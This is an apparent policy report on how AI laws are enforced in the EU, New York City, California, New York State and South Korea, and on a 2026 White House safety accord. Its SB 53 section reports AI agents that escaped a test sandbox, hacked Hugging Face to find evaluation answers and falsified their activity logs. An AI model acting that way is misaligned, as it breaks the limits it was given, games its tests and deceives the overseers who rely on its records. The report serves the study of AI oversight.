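The rules for general-purpose models arrived faster. The code of practice was ten weeks late, while the standards were more than a year late when the Omnibus passed. Model developers' duties began on their original date, but those for providers of hiring tools were delayed. The Commission's instructions on reporting incidents are a closer comparison. It published a template for reporting serious incidents involving the most powerful models in November 2025, but the following July it had still not published its final guidance on incidents involving high-risk systems.

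Enforcement was supposed to start on 2 August 2026 both at the AI Office, which gained its powers over general-purpose models, and at national authorities, which took responsibility for most of the rules on chatbots, deepfakes and banned practices. The AI Office sent its requests within three weeks, while Denmark still had no supervisor on the fourth day. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), said that effective enforcement would also depend on states naming authorities and giving them enough resources, steps that had been due a year earlier.

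The chains differed in more than length. The AI Office deals with a few dozen companies, many of which already had safety frameworks that the code could build on. The high-risk rules cover a vast range of software and products, from hiring tools to medical devices, and their standards have to be precise enough for an engineer to test against. A code that leaves more to each company's judgement can take less time to write. The summer's incidents also gave the AI Office a reason to act quickly that no national authority had. A central office might also have been late if it had had to write detailed standards for every kind of high-risk system.

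A short chain also depends heavily on the few people in it. According to the *New York Times* investigation, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided by late September whether to step up regulation, because they feared the economic and geopolitical costs if other countries did not follow. Their decision would directly affect the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. If one national authority is reluctant to act on hiring tools, another can still act in its own market. But the Commission has exclusive power over general-purpose models, so no national authority can take up a case against a developer that the Commission decides to leave alone.

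## New York City's law on audits of hiring software

New York City has regulated hiring software since July 2023, more than four years before the EU's postponed duties for these tools are due to begin. It was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and a single agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

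New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which characteristics the tool will assess. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones $500 to $1,500 each, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

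The law does not require a tool to pass its audit. An employer can publish poor results and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that decides who advances, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides that by the highest share for any group. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. In this invented example, a tool screens 400 applicants.

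| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 90 | 45% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0.89 |
| White applicants | 200 | 90 | 45% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0.89 |
| White men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.80 |
| White women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |

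The tool looks fairly even-handed when sex and race are considered separately, but it selects Black women at only 60% of the rate of the groups it selects most often. American officials have long used the rule of thumb that a ratio below 80% suggests a hiring practice deserves investigation.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor bases each group's ratio on the share of the group that scores above the median. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example in which software scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. That group has only 12 people, so one more score above the median would raise its ratio to 0.44. Auditors may leave out the ratios of groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids meaningless figures but hides how the tool treats the smallest minorities.

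The ratio measures only one kind of bias and does not cover age or disability. It also does not measure whether the tool finds good employees, so software that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.00.

### 391 employers, 18 audits

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested what a job seeker could learn under the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

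These figures are compatible with almost any level of compliance, so they do not prove widespread disobedience. An employer without a posted audit may not use hiring software, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its software falls outside it. It may also have paid for an audit and hidden the results, or posted them where the students did not look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

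We don't know how many of the 267 employers used tools that the law covers. If 20 did, the 14 published audits would represent 70% of them. If 200 did, the figure would be 7%. When the researchers asked the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell students. The students who looked for notices did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

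The published audits are probably not typical either. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8, but people who work in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding a bad result may be rational, because publishing it would give plaintiffs evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. Such a lawsuit can cost much more than the maximum penalty for a year of violations, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500.

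Public audits were still scarce a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits.

### How an employer leaves the law's scope

Null compliance is possible largely because of how the city defined a covered tool. The statute covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP's final rule limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

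Suppose an employer ranks applicants by combining a software score with a recruiter's rating. The law covers the tool if the score counts for 51% of the total, but probably not if the score and the rating count for 50% each, because the score then no longer outweighs every other criterion. The software treats applicants the same way in both cases. Only the employer knows the weights. Recruiters may also defer to the score more than its official weight would suggest, which an outsider could not see either.

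DCWP changed the definition between its first and second drafts "to ensure greater focus", after comments from employers, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups. Some revisions narrowed the law, but the final version broadened the list of techniques that count as machine learning or AI. The broader list matters less when an employer can avoid the law by adjusting a percentage.

A narrow definition has the advantage of rewarding employers for relying less on software. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. But the definition also means that two employers with identical software can be subject to different rules, and someone who applies to both cannot know why. Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result,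 and that employers file their audits in one public place.

### Waiting for complaints

The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found this enforcement "ineffective".

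DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received only two in two years, according to a technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The auditors tested the system by calling 311, the city's general hotline, with complaints about hiring tools, and three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was advised to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

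Better call handling would have helped only a little. Applicants can complain only if they realise that software was involved, know about the law and think complaining is worth the trouble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employers wrong 1,000 applicants, one in ten notices the software, one in ten of those knows the law, and one in five of those calls to complain. The hotline would then get two complaints and lose one or both. The multiplication resembles the Oakland calculation, except that here each step that fails protects the violator. An employer that sends no notice also removes the applicant's best chance of learning that there is something to complain about.

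DCWP reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff rechecked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. All 32 had appeared in published collections of bias audits, so they were among the employers most visibly trying to comply. The recheck is strong evidence that DCWP's reviews were poor, but it provides no evidence about employers that had published no audit.

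DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because an agency that seldom looks for violations is unlikely to find many. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions, staff training and better reviews of audits. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way of finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating everything the auditors had found.

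Sources disagree about whether the law lets DCWP investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues write that it does not, while Timko and Schmidt report that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. The statute at least partly supports Timko and Schmidt, since it lets the city's lawyers go to court over a violation and does not require a complaint first. Compelling an employer to reveal how it weights a score is harder, and the statute grants no specific power to do so.

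### Street-level bureaucracy

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of such choices in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He studied teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who have too little time and information when they apply broad rules to individual people. They cannot do everything the rules require, so they ration their work. They make people wait, favour cases they can finish, and let complicated forms discourage some of those who need help. These habits may begin as ways to cope with the workload, but they become the policy that the public experiences, even when the legislature wrote something different.

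Much of this fits DCWP. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency's head at the time told the City Council that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law. In implementation research, this is called an unfunded mandate. DCWP rationed its effort by relying on complaints, which left applicants to detect violations, and by taking what Mayuga called an "education-first approach". When it looked for problems itself, it chose companies whose audits were already public. Enforcing the law this way came close to creating a different one, under which employers that volunteered an audit might receive a light review and the others could expect to hear nothing.

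The department's other work supports the same explanation. In 2025 it filed three large cases against employment agencies, a kind of business it already inspected. A department short of staff would naturally choose those cases over disputes about how much weight a software score carried in hiring.

The officials Lipsky describes have more clients than they can handle, but hardly anybody came to DCWP about hiring software, so the pressure must have come from its other duties. A shortage of expertise also does not explain the Comptroller's finding that DCWP had not used its enforcement workbook, or its arrangement for technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, to decide whether companies were breaking the law. Low priority is a better explanation, because asking for help takes some staff time but much less than learning to audit algorithms.

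Mayuga blamed the previous mayor, Bill de Blasio, for the missing money, since the law took its final form in the last month of his term without his signature. But his successor's administration had been in office for almost three and a half years by the time of the testimony and could have asked for the money.

### A new commissioner in 2026

Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run DCWP. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among its early priorities. The law firm advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine's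 AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The Council has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

The department can act without waiting for complaints. In the first week of February, it inspected employment agencies across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 of them (DCWP, 2026). That campaign concerned the agencies' treatment of job seekers, not their software. It came about a month after the change of mayor, which suggests that leadership mattered at least as much as money, although the department had experience with employment agencies and has much less with algorithms.

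Law firms and audit companies have a commercial reason to warn employers of a crackdown, so their alerts are better evidence of what DCWP intends than of what it enforces. A penalty against an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing would be much better evidence of enforcement, because DCWP would first have had to find out how that employer makes its decisions.

### Lessons for safety audits of advanced models

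New York's difficulty with scope could easily recur in safety audits of advanced AI models. When OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, outsiders had no agreed definition for checking that claim. One remedy is to make companies register each exemption they claim, as the EU's AI Act does, so that claiming one without registering it is a violation.

A duty to publish results can also discourage honest testing if a bad result brings only lawsuits and embarrassment. New York set no pass mark, so the law gave employers no legal reason to fix a tool and some reason to hide its audit. A safety audit needs a rule about what happens after a bad result, or it may become an example of decoupling. Companies would be less tempted to hide full results if they sent them to a regulator and published a shorter version.

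New York's auditors had an agreed formula, an advantage that safety auditors lack. Even so, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Those questions are much harder for advanced models. An auditor can count how many women a hiring tool rejected last year, but there is no comparable record of the catastrophes a new model might cause. A yearly audit would also be too slow, since developers release new models every few months.

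Two other problems should be smaller than in New York. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an observer can list them and notice which have published nothing, at least for models they have released. These developers also control their own models and training data, so they can give an auditor full access, whereas a New York employer usually rents its software from a vendor and cannot. Complaints from the public would be even less useful than in New York, because most people harmed by a dangerous model would learn of the danger too late. Employees are more likely to see a skipped test in time, so complaints could work somewhat better if the law protected employees who report one.

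## California and South Korea: safety promises turned into legal duties

In January 2026, California became the first American state to legally require AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which includes duties for developers of very large models, took effect the same month. Companies faced no legal penalty for breaking the White House and Seoul commitments. Penalties give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less.

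### What SB 53 requires

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or single calculations. Later training counts towards the total, so a model that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its first training run and 3 × 10²⁵ in later refinement passes the threshold. Most of the duties fall on large developers, defined as those whose revenues, including those of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

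| Duty | Who has it | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Review every year, publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers, but only large ones must include risk assessments | By the model's release | The public |
| Summarise risks from models used inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
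| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |

The framework must explain how the company deals with catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

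Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only against a large developer. The maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million before late amendments, according to a California Legislature analysis. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million for breaching its rules on general-purpose models. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so a long breach might cost a company several million dollars, which is still a small sum for the largest developers.

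SB 53 also forbids developers to punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed this protection. It covers only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, and the amendments removed contractors. An engineer on a product team who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The narrow coverage therefore probably matters most when an employee sees a danger but no violation of the law.

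The law's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power for research, does not yet bind anyone. A 14-member group is supposed to design the cluster and report by January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if legislators fund it. That condition avoids an unfunded mandate, but it also allowed the legislature to announce a cluster without paying for one.

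### A company judged by its own framework

SB 53 lists the subjects that a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company must state its danger thresholds, but it chooses them and can change them later. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. The state had little ground to object under SB 53 because Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation.

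The duty to justify changes is still an improvement on the Seoul commitments, under which companies were expected to give explanations but faced no penalty if they didn't. SB 53 probably covers xAI, given the company's size. If it does, and if the change was material, xAI violated the law in June 2026 when it removed its limit on dishonesty without explanation.

The law does not seem to have led more companies to write frameworks, most likely because the developers it covers already had them. Companies publish these documents on their own websites, and the law does not require any state official to review them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

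The first well-known accusation came within six weeks, from a watchdog group called the Midas Project. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the company's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that its own framework required for such a model. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

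OpenAI answered that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It believed the model could not work that way, although it admitted it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

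The Midas Project has the better argument about timing, because a clarification that arrives with the model looks like a change made to suit that model. Whether OpenAI broke the law is harder to decide. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it does not excuse a failure to follow a framework on those grounds. A court would therefore have to decide what OpenAI's rule meant. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so other companies learned nothing from the case about how strictly the state would read their frameworks.

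### A hack below the reporting threshold

A harder case for the incident rules came that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off their usual safety filters. The agents found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke in to look for the test's answers. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 agents joined the attack, and agents falsified parts of their activity logs.

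In August Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Most kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The other kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and does not happen in an evaluation designed to bring out deception.

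KQED writes that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's text is less clear, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to elicit hacking, not falsified logs. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not cover the falsified logs, but would still have to show that they revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The officials who receive the reports evidently did not read the law that way.

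A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable, since trivial reports could overwhelm a small office. But an attack by hundreds of agents on another company is not trivial, and near misses are the best warning of future disasters. SB 53 does not require companies to report near misses and has no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes, citing earlier research.

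Even if OpenAI had been obliged to report the hack, the report would have gone to the state, and the public would have had no right to see it. The state's first summary of incidents is due in 2027 and will contain only anonymised totals. Ordinary citizens had little chance of knowing whether companies were following the law, since even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

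*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes the best case for the law. It argues that AI changes too fast for legislators to know which detailed rules will work, so a first law should make companies produce evidence that can inform later ones. The hack fits this argument poorly, because the evidence came from Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside researchers whom OpenAI chose to admit. OpenAI also got the researchers to agree not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. But the gap became visible within months of the law taking effect, and California began working to close it.

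*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that the state should expand the safeguards in SB 53. OpenAI had opposed that law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to prepare new safety plans. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that the plans revived parts of SB 1047, a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its author, Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, believes it would have covered the hack.

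The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents the resulting recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training and after release. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. These changes would fix the central weakness of SB 53, which is that companies set the only standard for their own conduct.

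However, they are not law, and the existing plans for auditors are much weaker. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that one recent statute creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors and another creates a register of auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so a law passed in 2027 would normally start in 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators voted to speed it up.

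### When a broken promise is deception

Without waiting for a stronger SB 53, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the hack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes claims about both deceptive safety statements and risks to the public.

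Bonta's accusation of misleading the public points to a second way of enforcing AI promises, which needs no AI statute. American consumer law forbids deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this ban at the federal level, and states have similar laws. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The company need not have intended to mislead.

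Some privacy promises have already become legal duties. In 2012 the FTC completed a settlement with Facebook over claims that it had broken its promises about users' data, and Facebook accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, so the large penalty came only after a second failure.

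In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC has not established that either company broke the law.

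The easiest statements to challenge this way would be false claims about the present, such as a company's claim that it tests every model before release. A promise about the future is harder to enforce, because a company can make it sincerely and then change its mind. Anthropic openly announced that it would no longer pause alone, which is hard to call deceptive, although customers might complain about what they believed before. Materiality is another obstacle, since many people probably choose a chatbot for its price and quality and have never heard of its developer's safety framework.

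Deception law on its own also discourages companies from making safety promises, because a company that promises nothing can hardly break a promise. SB 53 addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a framework and forbidding them to mislead people about whether they follow it. Developers can still reduce their legal risk by writing the framework vaguely.

Other states have also used consumer law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users, and Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists deceptive trade practices among the claims. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted each misled customer as one violation, a thousand customers could cost OpenAI up to $10 million, ten times the maximum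 for one violation of SB 53.

After the Hugging Face hack, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to Altman that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. MLex (2026) reports that they told the company to preserve all related records. A state without a frontier AI law can sue under such laws, but usually only after something has gone wrong, whereas SB 53 requires a framework beforehand.

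### New York and federal attempts to override state laws

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53 in requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Under the terms she announced then, it applies from 1 January 2027, a year after California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, though the shorter deadline helps only with events that meet the law's definition of an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also planned a dedicated oversight office, which might find violations that a prosecutor with many other duties would miss.

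Federal law could preempt, or displace, all these state duties. Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws but had dropped it from the bill by July 2025, after opposition that included letters from California Attorney General Bonta. The Federal Communications Commission then asked whether it could override such laws. Bonta and other attorneys general replied that it had no authority to do so (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*). Moses notes that the Justice Department also has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's.

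CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes the federal opposition to fear that regulation will slow AI development. Companies also object, fairly, to following different rules in different states, though the three laws are similar enough that one framework might satisfy them all. SB 53 already offers a compromise on incident reporting, since the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal rule instead if that rule is at least as strict.

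The president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, and a task force can only ask courts to strike one down. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026. But the threat may weaken implementation, because a state has less reason to hire specialists for a law that might not last. *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (Hu and Dastin, 2026) reports that California at least began to build an AI oversight unit in the attorney general's office. Unlike New York City's consumer agency, that office had already shown it would demand a company's records.

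### South Korea's year without fines

Binding rules are still uncommon in jurisdictions without a developer of the most advanced models. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty such jurisdictions, counting the EU as a single jurisdiction, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers much more than SB 53. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, describes three groups of duties:

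- Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and label realistic artificial images, sound and video.
- Operators of high-impact AI must manage risks, protect users, keep records and provide human oversight.
- Developers of large advanced models must identify, assess and reduce risks.

The threshold for the third group is 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's, but the criteria also include state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights. A developer can calculate the number of operations fairly precisely, but it can more easily argue that its model is no longer state of the art or that the model's effect on rights is limited.

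Foreign companies above certain size thresholds, such as a million daily users in South Korea, must appoint a representative there, so the government has someone to contact when the developer is in California. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which is responsible for the Act, can order a company to correct a violation and fine it for ignoring the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, so a large developer has more to fear from an order to suspend a service than from the fine.

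The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally not impose fines or conduct fact-finding investigations except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The EU postponed its high-risk duties, whereas South Korea let the duties begin and postponed their enforcement. This lets companies practise under real rules, and conscientious ones will start work at once, but others can put it off for all of 2026.

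So far there is more evidence of what the ministry has done to implement the law than of what companies have done. The ministry has opened a help desk and published guidelines on high-impact AI, company duties, impact assessments, labelling and the safety of advanced models. These are useful, but they don't show whether any developer has assessed its models properly. The ministry also gave up the easiest way to find out when it postponed investigations as well as fines. It could have inspected companies during the first year without punishing them, and used what it learned to clarify the guidelines before fines begin.

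## The September 2026 White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four steps, which apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models:

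1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what their developer intends) during training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and the company should ensure that its models do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
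3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, but under legal requirements that the accord lacks. American law requires listed companies to have an outside audit, against accounting rules they did not write, by a firm registered with a federal oversight board.

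Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce a moral duty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that it might make sense to make the four steps law one day.

The companies were already taking some of the accord's steps, or had promised to, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the White House that the way to address AI's risks was "still under discussion".

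### The task force and its deadlines

On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the accord. Five days later, Trump named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the FTC, Andrew Ferguson, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Clayton chairs it, and Ferguson is one of three vice chairs. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also run a working group on the accord, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

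The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until around 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports or inadequate corrections, but the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

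The accord itself had no deadlines. The task force and the six companies agreed on some deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, and these appear in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
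| Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | End of January 2027 |

The last commitment is the weakest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting, so a company that tried and failed would still have met the commitment. As of 6 December, the commitments were still voluntary and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

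The deadlines are in an awkward order, because companies must hire their auditors a month before the audit standards are due. The board committees may review compliance before the auditors have reported. If an audit takes eight weeks and starts when the standards are due, it will end on 28 March, more than six weeks after the task force's 120 days run out. If the task force has disbanded by then, there may be nobody in government waiting for the results.

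### One audit, worked backwards

The accord starts at the top, with what a company's leaders should set up. The political scientist Richard Elmore called this approach forward mapping and criticised it in *Backward Mapping* (1979) for assuming that policymakers control everything that affects the result. He proposed starting with the specific behaviour that makes a policy necessary. The analyst decides what should happen instead, then works back up through the organisations involved, asking how much each level can affect the behaviour and what it would need to do so. The analyst chooses a policy last, and it should put resources where they will have the most effect.

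Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face hack. Executives had called for faster testing of models, and the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. A first behaviour to change, then, is testing a new model's hacking ability in an environment that may not contain the model. Teams at AI companies should instead wait until somebody has shown that the environment is secure.

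The table lists the steps in one audit of the controls around this model, working backward from that decision. A step is settled if the accord, the December statement or a company's own agreement determines it, open if none of them does, and unknown if a company may have decided it but has not told the public.

| Step | What the step must provide | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | A strong reason to wait, or somebody who can stop the test | Open: the accord has no penalty, and its four steps name nobody who can stop a test |
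| Publication | Enough information for outsiders to object | Open: the auditor reports to the board, and the accord's four steps include no report to the public |
| Board decision | Directors who can overrule executives | Partly settled: a committee receives the reports, but its power to halt work is open |
| Findings | A clear answer before the test begins | Open: the auditor has no deadline |
| Access | Permission to attack the test environment, read its logs and question staff | Partly settled at Anthropic and OpenAI, unknown at the other four |
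| Auditor's competence and pay | People who understand the model and can afford to give bad news | Unknown at most companies, and the accord sets no qualifications |
| Standard | A definition of "secure" that an environment could fail to meet | Open: each company writes its own by 31 January |

The accord is vaguest about the steps closest to the team's decision. It gives each company an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a committee, but the people who start the test may be under pressure to finish it quickly. Elmore's method would put most of the effort into those steps. For instance, a company could forbid anyone to start such a test until the internal safety team had approved the environment. This rule would cost little and would not depend on the outside auditor. The standards due in January could include it, but the accord does not require it.

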